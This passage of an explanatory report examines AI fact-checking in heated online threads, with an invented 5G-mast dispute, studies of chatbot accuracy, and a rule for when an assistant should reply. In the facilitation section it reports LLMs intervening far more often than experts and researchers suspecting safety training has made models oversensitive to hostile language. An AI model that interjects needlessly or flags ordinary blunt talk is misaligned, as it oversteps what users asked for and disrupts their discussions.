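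### Whether the audience explains the difference

Psychologists use the word "face" for the standing people try to keep in the eyes of others. A public correction threatens it, while a private one lets people change their minds without anybody watching. Boissin and colleagues similarly suggest that talking privately to an LLM makes it socially easier to admit doubt. Rand's remark about embarrassment is consistent with this.

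The evidence that public correction fails and private correction works is weaker than it looks, partly because the public and private studies measured different things. The Twitter and X studies recorded what people posted, while the chatbot experiments mainly asked people what they believed. Both outcomes could occur in the same person, who might accept a correction and still spend the evening retweeting angry material. Nobody knows whether the users in the Twitter experiment believed the false stories less the next day, or whether people who talked to the chatbot went on to share better news.

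Privacy alone also did little in the antisemitism experiment. People who read only the warning had no audience, yet their beliefs changed much less than those of people who received evidence. The participant who was sick of talking to a pile of wires had no audience either. And when Ballot and colleagues asked people how much the conversation had threatened their face, the answers didn't predict who changed their minds. These results count against face as a full explanation, but they can't rule it out, because none of the experiments compared people with and without an audience.

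Length is a plausible alternative explanation to embarrassment. The Twitter bots posted a sentence or two and a link, which many users probably never opened. The chatbot in the 2024 experiment wrote 1.4 million words, or at least 640 per participant. In the survey experiments by Altay and colleagues, very short comments barely changed onlookers' beliefs, even though onlookers risked no embarrassment.

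Tailoring a correction to the person may also matter. Rabb and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave for believing in the "Great Replacement", a theory that somebody is deliberately replacing white populations. Sixty percent of the reasons were each given by only one participant. A standard fact-check can't cover reasons that vary so much, but an LLM can respond to whatever the person has just written. However, tailored conversations also tend to be long, so the experiments don't easily separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of length.

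The people in the chatbot experiments had also volunteered for a study, while strangers corrected the Twitter users without being asked. Participants could leave if they disliked the conversation. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 43 percent dropped out when told they were talking to an AI, and 47 percent when told they were talking to an expert. Rabb and colleagues checked whether dropouts could account for their result by assuming that nobody who left during the conversation had changed their mind, and the effect remained. That check covers people who quit, but not people who would never have agreed to take part, and a homeowner who has spent an hour arguing with strangers may well be one of them.

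An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the correction at a time. It would need to measure both beliefs and later reposts in the same people.

| Possible cause | What researchers could change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Send the same words as a public reply or as a private message | People react better to the private message |
| Length | Post either a sentence with a link or several paragraphs of evidence, both in public | The longer reply works better despite the audience |
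| Tailoring | Keep the length fixed, and answer either the poster's own reasons or the claim in general | The answer to the poster's own reasons works better |
| Volunteering | Ask posters whether they want a private conversation, then message a random half of them whatever they answered | The messages work only on those who said yes |

A platform could run this test more easily than outside researchers could. Martel and colleagues could not privately message the Twitter users in their experiment, even to tell them about it afterwards, because those users didn't follow the bots. X can already put a note under someone's post and open a private Grok chat with the same person, so it could deliver the same correction publicly or privately.

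## Isolating the disputed claim and checking it

In the experiments on corrections, the researchers knew which claims were false before anyone took part. An assistant that a user tags in a live thread starts without that knowledge, and a wrong answer will mislead the onlookers who wanted help. An operator can reduce this risk by making the system work through six steps before it drafts anything:

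1. Split the thread into separate claims, including the claims in the replies.
2. Mark each claim as factual, predictive, evaluative or about motives.
3. Restate the factual claim in terms its author would accept.
4. Find primary evidence, such as official guidance, data or the original study.
5. Grade how much confidence the evidence supports.
6. Abstain from a verdict where the evidence is missing.

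In an invented thread, people argue about a phone company's plan to put a 5G mast beside a primary school in a British town. A mother posts, "The radiation from this thing breaks your DNA. Half that class will have cancer in ten years, and the council doesn't care because the phone company is paying them." A man replies, "You idiot, 5G is proven to be completely safe," and several others also call her an idiot. A neighbour writes that nobody should put a mast next to a playground, whatever the science says. Then an onlooker tags the assistant and asks, "Is this true?"

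### Sorting the claims

The onlooker's "this" could refer to any of five statements.

| Statement | Type | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| The radiation breaks your DNA | Factual | Check it against physics and health research |
| Half the class will have cancer in ten years | Predictive | Report what current evidence implies about the risk |
| The council doesn't care because the company is paying it | Motive, with a factual part | Look for a payment in public records and leave the motive alone |
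| 5G is proven to be completely safe | Factual | Check it as strictly as the first claim |
| Nobody should put a mast next to a playground | Evaluative | Leave it to the residents |

The heat pump thread also mixed facts, values and motives, but this one adds a prediction, which nobody can confirm until the ten years have passed. The claim about the council shows why a sentence may need splitting further. If the mast stands on council land, the council may well receive rent, and its accounts would show that. But rent doesn't prove that councillors are ignoring a danger.

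The man who called the mother an idiot also made a factual claim, and a system that looks only for mistakes in her post won't check it.

### Restating the claim

"Breaks your DNA" could mean that the radio waves snap the molecule directly, or that living near the mast somehow damages DNA. The mother probably means the second and may never have thought about the difference. If the assistant refutes only the first, she can fairly object that nobody has answered her. She would probably accept this restatement: "radio waves from this mast will damage the DNA of the children at the school". The assistant then has to check whether the waves can break DNA directly and whether they could do harm in another way.

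Restating the claim also helps keep the system from answering a slightly different question. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). In about a third of the errors, the chatbot had found a source on the right topic but with different details, and answered from that. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10 to 12 percent. A search about 5G masts could similarly turn up research on phones held against the head, where the exposure is quite different.

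A user's question can also mislead the assistant by assuming the disputed claim, as when somebody asks why the council is letting 5G break children's DNA. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to their questions, the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from between 88 and 96 percent to between 19 and 70 percent. The worst, GPT-5, accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so the figures don't show how often chatbots fail in everyday use. But people in hostile threads often ask loaded questions, and restating the question neutrally before searching removes the assumption.

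### Checking the physics

Radio waves, like light, deliver their energy in packets called photons. Photons interact with atoms and molecules one at a time, as Michigan State University's *Introduction to Quantum Physics* explains, so the energy of a single photon determines what the radiation can do to a molecule. That energy is E = hf, where f is the frequency and h is Planck's constant, about 4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵ electronvolt-seconds. (An electronvolt is a tiny unit of energy convenient for atoms.) For a mast transmitting at 3.5 GHz, or 3.5 billion cycles per second:

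E = (4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵) × (3.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.0000145 electronvolts

Knocking an electron out of an atom, which physicists call ionisation, generally takes at least 10 electronvolts. The photon from the mast has about 1/690,000 of that energy. Ionisation matters here because it can damage DNA, and it requires radiation such as X-rays or gamma rays, according to US Federal Communications Commission guidance that RF Cafe reproduces. The US public health agency also says on its page *About Non-Ionizing Radiation* that the type of radiation the mast emits lacks the energy to remove electrons.

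A well-informed supporter of the mother might fairly object that ultraviolet light damages DNA without ionising it. Breaking a chemical bond can take only a few electronvolts, but a photon from the mast would need about 200,000 times more energy to break even a 3-electronvolt bond. *Radiofrequency Safety*, from the engineering body IEEE, confirms that radio waves don't carry enough energy per photon to break chemical bonds directly. A more powerful transmitter wouldn't change this, since it sends out more photons of the same energy.

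### What the physics leaves open

The calculation settles whether the mast's photons can break DNA directly. It doesn't show that radio waves are harmless at every strength, because absorbed radio energy heats tissue, and enough heat injures people. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), a scientific body, recommends exposure limits for frequencies from 100 kHz to 300 GHz in its *Guidelines for limiting exposure to electromagnetic fields* (2020). Few studies had tested exposures far above the older limits, so ICNIRP also drew on research on how heat from other sources affects health.

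Whether this mast stays within the limits is a separate factual question. An assistant can't answer it without the company's exposure calculations or measurements taken at the playground.

The effects of long-term exposure below the heating threshold are harder to settle, because photon energy alone can't rule out every indirect effect. Researchers have studied such exposure extensively "without showing any conclusive evidence of adverse health effects", according to an ICNIRP statement quoted by Medical Xpress (2020). This is reassuring, but weaker than "proven to be completely safe". ICNIRP's *Annual Report 2025* describes a project group drafting a research agenda on remaining gaps in knowledge about all the kinds of radiation ICNIRP covers. The man's claim is therefore too strong, though the mother's claim about DNA is much further from the evidence.

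None of this determines where the mast should go. According to EMFs.info, ICNIRP's 1998 guidelines are based only on the science and leave governments to weigh other factors. Residents who accept every figure above can still object to the mast's effect on the view or to a lack of consultation, and the decision belongs to them and the planning authorities. The assistant could explain how to object, but even for that it would need a local source. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, repeatedly asked leading chatbots 22 questions over ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reports that several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

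### Grading confidence and abstaining

The assistant's confidence should depend on the evidence, because an LLM can write as fluently about a guess as about a well-supported fact. In the mast thread, it can be highly confident that the waves don't break DNA directly, since the physics is well tested, official bodies agree and anyone can repeat the calculation. It can be fairly confident that research hasn't established long-term harm. That research doesn't support the forecast that half the class will get cancer. The assistant has no evidence about whether the mast complies with the limits or about the council's motives, so it should give no verdict on either.

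Failing to find evidence for a claim is different from finding that it is false. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an audit of 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles that LLMs had written from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the auditors could confirm fell from 94 to 56 percent. The share they found to be false stayed under 2 percent, and most of the drop came from claims they couldn't verify either way. A bot that labels every unconfirmed claim "false" would therefore mislabel many accurate claims about obscure subjects.

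NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots with false claims from the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, while the share of answers repeating the false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. The chatbots had gained access to the live web during that year, and NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* attributes the rise partly to their treating unreliable sites as credible. In January 2026, the rate of repeating false claims across 11 chatbots was still above 28 percent, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

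### How accurate AI checking is

LLMs check claims well when given the right evidence. The clearest comparison is in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, a Stanford-led study by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025). They asked 15 models to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 political claims. The models could choose one of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not Enough Information". The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 using macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on each rating.

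Without web search or supplied summaries, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Versions built for step-by-step reasoning scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's models, which rarely cited anything useful. GPT-4o scored 0.90 when the researchers instead gave it summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles.

Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mainly had to recognise which article matched the claim and repeat its rating. The result therefore shows how well an LLM can apply an existing fact-check, rather than how well it can investigate a new claim. The low scores without help also overstate how badly the models did, because a model that answered "Mostly false" was marked wrong if PolitiFact had written "False". All 15 models are now old. Still, an operator whose bot keeps encountering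 the same technical myths can apply the finding by giving it a library of official guidance and existing fact-checks.

The choice of sources also affects how a hostile audience receives the answer. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99 percent of the sources the search-enabled models cited were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but that the mix leaned to the political left.

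Newer models are very good at judging scientific claims against evidence they are given. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system combining several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, that scored 96.2 percent on a development test. The claims in that test came in pairs, which gave the system a clue that a real thread wouldn't provide. A model that judges a claim correctly can also add errors when it writes up the answer. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent when summarising a document they were given, where a hallucination is a statement the document doesn't support. It is therefore worth comparing each sentence of a draft with its source before posting, even when the verdict is right.

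Chatbots do less well when they have to find the evidence themselves. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test with NewsGuard in mid-July. The testers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December and asked six popular chatbots with web access two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

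NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. One answer from Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunking, and an onlooker skimming a thread wouldn't have read that far. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, improves such answers simply by asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it. An operator could build that second attempt into the system.

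### Documented claims and breaking news

The mother's claim about DNA is relatively easy to check because the physics was settled long ago and official bodies have published explanations that won't change much by next month. A claim about last night's explosion may have no reliable evidence behind it yet, and early reports may be incomplete or wrong. If the claim rests on a video, the assistant also has to work out where the footage came from, which may take more than reading text.

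The Israel-Iran war of June 2025 was an early test of AI fact-checking during fast-moving news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict. One AI-generated video, which appeared to show a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv, drew more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 answers. Grok both confirmed and denied that strikes had damaged the airport, sometimes within the same minute, and it also placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

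Before a Community Note appeared on the video, Grok accepted in 31 percent of its answers that the footage showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok began citing the note about a minute after the note's earliest known appearance and became more accurate, though some answers still treated the video as real. Grok did better with a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it couldn't verify the claim.

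Current models still make mistakes of this kind. Full Fact (2026) collected 39 major errors by chatbots over five months, many involving fake images or real footage with a false caption. Grok accepted an AI-generated video of a cost of living protest as real, and did so again after Full Fact had published its fact-check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro insisted that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. This collection of errors doesn't give a failure rate. In Full Fact's separate test of 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID, none of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the sensitive questions.

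Chatbots can still answer badly on well-documented subjects. When researchers questioned five chatbots in February 2025 about cancer, vaccines and other health topics, half of the answers were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Those models are now old, and the researchers wrote the prompts to push them towards misinformation, but people arguing about a mast will also push chatbots that way.

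### Evidence a bot can't reach

A bot may not be able to retrieve good evidence that is online. DiResta found that state and local government sites in the United States often block automated retrieval, as social platforms do. An election official might explain an odd ballot count on Facebook, where any voter can read it, but DiResta's AI note writer has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the explanation somewhere it can reach.

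Unreliable sites are often easier for bots to read. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell bots which pages to avoid. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among sites with this file, 60.0 percent of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A bot that respects these files may therefore see a worse selection of sources than a person would.

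Finding the right source is the hardest part for current systems. Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70 percent of errors to chatbots that found nothing relevant or used the wrong source. Secondary sources can often fill the gap for widely reported news. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC in their test, yet it answered 90.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. All the chatbots did worst in Hindi, for which they often relied on English-language sources. They also struggled with very local details, which a dispute about one mast in one town is likely to depend on.

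Searching won't help with some claims because nobody has investigated them yet. DiResta points out that rumours are powerful partly because some turn out to be true, and that someone who knows the circumstances has to look into each one. On election day, the officials who could investigate are busy running the election. During the 2020 election, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a website that quickly explained viral rumours, using its contacts with local officials. A bot can pass on such explanations, but it can't phone a polling station to ask what happened to the envelopes in a photograph.

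### The cost of a wrong or unsure answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured how an AI fact-checker's errors and hedges affect readers in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which was already dated when the paper appeared. It rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only three of the true ones, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

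Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks did, mostly by increasing belief in the true headlines. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, the share of participants who believed it fell by 12.75 percentage points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points. The second result is less certain because it comes from only two headlines, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.69 to 16.35 points.

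The increase may have come from the way ChatGPT expressed doubt. Its unsure answers often began with "It is possible that" before stating that it had no information, so a reader could take the opening as mild support for the headline. An assistant that posts "it is possible that the council is hiding something" in the mast thread could have the same effect. An operator can have the system withhold its verdict by posting nothing, or by naming the record that would settle the matter without calling the claim possible. The experiment tested neither option.

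## Deciding whether to speak

Suppose the assistant in the mast thread has checked the mother's claim and is confident that radio waves don't break DNA directly. Its operator still has to decide whether posting this would do more good than harm. People who favour AI correction mostly point to its speed and coverage, while critics worry about who controls it and what happens to the people who used to correct others.

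### The case for stepping in

Grok is much faster than Community Notes. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check? True!* compares the two on 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about in January and February 2026, when X didn't limit Grok's replies to subscribers. Half of Grok's answers arrived within 59 seconds. When a note appeared, it typically came 7.3 hours after a user first tagged Grok, by which time many readers of a popular post will have moved on.

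Grok also covers far more posts than notes do. Months later, only 3.3 percent of the posts it had answered about displayed a note, and 84.4 percent had never received even a draft. Of the posts that Grok clearly judged true or false, it judged 51.4 percent true. X doesn't display notes that only confirm a post, so somebody who wrongly doubts a true post can get help from a Grok reply but not from a note. However, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), cited by Wack and Warren, found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences.

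Another advantage of an LLM is that it can answer the fortieth person as evenly as the first. The heating engineer insulted the homeowner in his first reply, and most people would be tempted to do the same by their tenth. An LLM can also take the abuse that would otherwise go to whoever volunteered the correction, which matters to a nurse who would have to correct a vaccine rumour under her own name. But onlookers still see the insults, which are no more pleasant to read when they are aimed at a bot.

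*Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) summarises a broader argument from the philosopher Dan Williams's March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Williams argues that social media shifted power from experts to the public, and that the growing use of LLMs is shifting influence back towards expert opinion. On this view, an assistant that answers in a thread brings expert knowledge to people who weren't looking for it.

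### The case for staying out

One objection is that nobody authorized the assistant to judge what strangers tell each other. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) describes a growing dispute over the role of fact-checking, driven partly by political actors co-opting it. A homeowner could therefore reasonably ask whose side the bot is on. Operators can reply that a user who tags the assistant has asked for an answer, and that a Community Note needs raters' approval. An uninvited reply has neither kind of permission, and some communities don't want bots at all.

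Another objection is that a few companies could become the arbiters of fact. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, warn that AI companies are reshaping what people learn through decisions the public can't see. Roper complains that society has swapped media owners for AI technocrats who have no interest in challenging the powerful. A commenter on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) points out that the largest models are expensive to run, which keeps control with the corporations that can afford it. Each platform can also have its own arbiter. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an assistant on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, that lets users get a fact-check in the middle of an argument without leaving the app.

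X's Community Notes team answers that users, not the company or its AI, decide which notes appear. This is a good answer for notes, but it doesn't apply to Grok's replies, which appear without a vote. Even with notes, raters can only choose among the drafts they get. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, replied that people clearly value these notes. Raters can reject a bad note, but they have less control over which posts get a draft.

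Critics also fear that people will stop correcting each other. In January 2026, Indicator described Community Notes as already in "gentle decline" and suggested that AI writers might weaken the incentive for people to contribute. It had earlier reported signs of fatigue among volunteers, with roughly 90 percent of notes going unpublished. Researchers know little about what motivates these volunteers to continue, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

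The evidence is mixed on whether AI covers posts that volunteers would miss. Grok and the volunteers mostly deal with different posts. Only 7,745 of the 69,157 posts in the study by Bobek and colleagues overlapped with Community Notes. Miller and colleagues report that 42 percent of posts with a published note had drafts only from AI writers, while 30 percent had drafts only from people. They take this as evidence that AI adds coverage, but volunteers might have written notes for some of the 42 percent if an AI draft hadn't already been there.

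Their other figures suggest that people now write fewer of the notes that get published. The number published each day rose by 86 percent between September 2025, just before AI writers arrived, and September 2026. For every 100 notes published before, there are now 186. If X's own Community Writer still had its June share of 52 percent, it wrote about 97 of those. That would leave 89 for human writers and all other AI writers together, fewer than the 100 that people wrote before. AI may not be the main cause of this drop, since the programme was already declining.

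The last objection is that a correction can draw attention to a claim that hardly anyone has seen. The experiments with invented news reports suggest that this rarely leads people to believe the claim. But the correction does little good either, because few people believe the claim in the first place. X's Community Writer already skips posts with too few viewers to earn a note, mainly to save raters' time. Needless corrections also annoy people. According to R Street (2026), raters praised AI notes for being direct, neutral and well sourced, but their most common criticism was that the notes were unnecessary.

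### Turning the arguments into a rule

An operator can weigh these arguments by comparing what a correction would gain if it is right with what it would cost if it is wrong. The comparison needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the correction is right.
- b is the benefit if it is right.
- h is the harm if it is wrong.
- c is the cost of interrupting, which the thread bears either way.

The assistant should speak only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm plus the cost of interrupting:

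p × b > (1 − p) × h + c

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives h − ph + c. Moving ph to the left and dividing by b + h then gives the minimum confidence:

p > (h + c) / (b + h)

Suppose a wrong correction does three times as much harm as a right one does good, because it misleads onlookers and makes them less likely to trust the next correction. Suppose also that interrupting does harm equal to a fifth of that good. With b = 1, h = 3 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 3.2 / 4, or 0.8. These numbers and those in the table below are illustrative, but they show how the answer depends on the situation.

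| Situation | b | h | c | Minimum p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thread | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Ten times as many onlookers | 10 | 30 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| A tenth as many onlookers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | No value is high enough |
| Someone has already posted a good answer | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| The correction would name the culprit in a crime | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.96 |
| The post recommends mixing bleach with another cleaner | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

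A larger audience increases both the benefit and the harm. If the disruption from interrupting stays the same, the threshold falls towards h / (b + h), which is 0.75 here, but never below it. An assistant that is only 60 percent sure therefore shouldn't post just because a thread has gone viral. With a very small audience, the disruption outweighs the benefit of even a correct answer, so the assistant should stay silent however sure it is. A good existing answer also makes posting less worthwhile because it leaves less for the assistant to add.

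The low threshold in the bleach example applies only to warnings, because a needless warning does little harm. If the assistant is 20 percent sure the post is false, it can tell people not to mix the products until they have checked the labels, but it can't announce that the post is false.

A tag lowers c, the penalty for interrupting, because somebody has asked for the answer. If c falls to zero in the ordinary thread, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.75. But a tag isn't always a real question. When Wack and Warren had an LLM sort requests to Grok, it classed 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. Other researchers, who counted jokes in different ways, got roughly 5 to 10 percent.

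The operator also has to estimate p for each kind of claim, because accuracy varies so much between settled science and breaking news. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against trusting it on a single fast-moving story. An assistant that uses its average accuracy for every claim will speak too often about breaking news, such as an explosion the night before, and too rarely about settled science, such as photon energy.

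Waiting can be better than either speaking now or staying silent for good. Suppose the assistant is 70 percent sure about a claim in the ordinary thread. Speaking now has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.9 − 0.2, or −0.4. If it waits two hours for an official statement, its confidence may rise to 90 percent, but half the onlookers will have gone, which halves both b and h. The expected value is then 0.45 − 0.15 − 0.2, or 0.1, so the answer is worth posting even to the smaller audience.

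### What facilitators and models do

The rule depends on harms that nobody has measured in real threads. Another approach is to check whether an LLM would step in at the same moments as experienced people. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) does this for facilitation, which means taking an active part in a discussion to improve it.

They found that earlier researchers had used three definitions of a needed intervention:

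- Escalation: a facilitator should intervene at the point where the discussion would otherwise get out of hand.
- Professional practice: the right moment is whenever a professional facilitator would have spoken.
- Human judgement: an intervention is needed when observers agree that it is.

The choice of definition matters because the definitions can give different answers for the same conversation. If a facilitator calms an argument before it escalates, a researcher looking for escalation would miss a successful intervention. Professional facilitators also say things that hardly count as interventions, such as "Thank you, Joe."

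For their survey, Tsirmpas and colleagues asked ten experts in computational social science to read six-comment excerpts from online and spoken discussions. The experts rated whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or leave the conversation alone. Six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did the same task.

Most of the experts usually preferred to leave the conversation alone, and they were more confident in that choice than in any decision to intervene. The models chose to intervene much more often, especially to offer encouragement. In 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the choice most of the models made. The clearest cases were conversations in which people were exchanging stories and views. In one, several speakers discussed gender, education and changes in the job market, and the experts saw no need for a facilitator.

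The researchers then tested the narrower question of whether a model, given a few comments, can predict if a professional facilitator will speak next. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted. Across five datasets, the best LLM on each scored between 0.33 and 0.48. ModernBERT, a much smaller text classifier that the researchers trained for the task, did better on every dataset but scored only 0.39 to 0.52. When ModernBERT predicted an intervention, it was right only 32 to 42 percent of the time.

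Most of the LLMs also intervened too rarely in debates and other spoken discussions, but too often in Wikipedia disputes, which were the closest thing in the data to a heated thread. The researchers suspect that safety training has made the models oversensitive to hostile language.

The study used older open models, so its results don't show how a current commercial assistant would behave. Facilitation is also much broader than correction. It includes thanking people, summarising their views and bringing in those who haven't spoken, so a model that praises too readily won't necessarily correct too readily. Still, an operator should test an assistant's timing separately from its accuracy, because an assistant can give a correct answer at a bad moment.

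Training can change when a model speaks, but reducing one kind of error tends to increase another. *DiscussLLM* (2025) describes teaching a model to produce a special "silent" output whenever it has nothing useful to add. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) built on this with 16,000 artificial group conversations, some of which called for a factual correction. They measured how often models spoke when they should have stayed silent and how often they failed to speak when they should have.

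| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Missed a moment to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 13% |
| After training on examples | 4% | 52% |
| After further training with unequal penalties | 23% | 19% |

Like h, b and c in the rule, the unequal penalties in the last version set how much worse one error is than the other. An operator who thinks needless replies do more damage than missed corrections might prefer the version that replied needlessly only 4 percent of the time, even though it missed half of its chances. However, LLMs wrote all of these conversations, and real threads are messier.

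### Forecasting when a conversation will turn hostile

An assistant could also decide when to step in by predicting whether a thread will turn hostile. Researchers have worked on this since 2018 through a task called Conversations Gone Awry. A model reads a conversation one comment at a time and has to raise an alarm before somebody makes a personal attack, or raise none if no attack comes. Many of the conversations come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. There, the researchers identify attacks from comments that moderators removed for rudeness.

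*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on nearly 20,000 of these conversations. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 2, was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It raised a false alarm in 34 percent of the conversations that stayed civil. CRAFT, a well-known model from 2019, was right 63 percent of the time and raised false alarms in 56 percent of the civil conversations.

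Without special training, general-purpose LLMs can overpredict trouble even more. GPT-4o, now an old model, predicted trouble in 73.6 percent of a set of Wikipedia conversations, according to *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025). *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) describes asking an LLM to summarise how programmers arguing on GitHub are treating each other before it makes a forecast. That might suit technical disputes, where people can disagree bluntly about code without being hostile.

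*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) measured how well people predict attacks in conversations. Nine volunteers read conversations comment by comment and chose when to raise an alarm. In their second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6 percent of civil conversations, compared with 36.2 percent for the best model on the same sample, but they also missed more of the real attacks. The volunteers seemed to recognise which tense moments would pass. They weren't simply harder to alarm, since they often acted at lower tension than the model did.

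The researchers gave the model a rough version of this skill. Whenever it was about to raise an alarm, software generated ten possible next replies. If at least eight of them would calm things down, the model waited for another comment. On the full test set, this cut the false alarm rate from 34.3 to 26.7 percent without lowering overall accuracy, but the share of real attacks the model caught fell from 76.1 to 68.4 percent.

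When the model waited, the next reply often contained phrases such as "I would argue", which keep the disagreement focused on the argument. The phrase "people like you" was more likely to appear in the next reply after the model raised the alarm. In the mast thread, a reply asking what the mother means by "breaks your DNA" would be a reason to wait.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real platform than in the test, where half of the conversations ended in an attack. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 threads on a platform did. The model without the waiting step would catch 38 of them and raise 326 false alarms, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong. With the waiting step, it would catch 34 and raise 254 false alarms, which is an improvement, but most of its alarms would still be wrong. In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, 62 percent of people using such a system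 said false alarms were a common problem.

A public reminder to stay civil could start a quarrel if people were only being blunt. It makes more sense to use a forecast of hostility privately, to alert a human moderator or warn a user about the reply they are drafting. The forecast can also help time a correction, but it can't justify one, because a thread's tone doesn't show whether its claims are true.

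### A checklist for the operator

An operator can work down the table below and stop at the first row that applies. Any one reason for silence is enough, but a public reply has to meet every condition in the last row. However, if a post could get someone hurt soon, such as the advice about bleach, a brief public warning may be justified well before the assistant is sure.

| Choice | Conditions |
|---|---|
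| Stay silent | The dispute is about values or motives; or the tag is plainly a joke; or hardly anyone will see the post; or a good answer is already easy to find; or the community doesn't allow bots |
| Wait | Better evidence is likely soon and enough onlookers will still be there to read it; or the latest replies suggest that the people involved are sorting it out themselves |
| Answer privately | A user has asked for help, and either the answer depends on their own circumstances or a public reply would embarrass someone without helping many onlookers |
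| Speak publicly | The claim is factual and matters to the people reading; the assistant's confidence clears the threshold for that kind of claim; the reply adds something new; and somebody asked for it or the operator has permission to post |

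## Replying inside the thread

A reply is the quickest way to show a correction to the people arguing. X users have requested enough replies from Grok and Perplexity for researchers to study who asks for them, how reliable they are and how many people see them. Uninvited replies are harder to study, and researchers who covertly tested them on Reddit abandoned publication.

### Who asks, and about whom

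Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to fact-check a post, made between February and September 2025. A September 2026 revision, cited by Wack and Warren, puts the total at 1,555,275. By the original count, these requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Most concerned politics, economics or current events.

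People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. But users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and crowds of raters found the same pattern.

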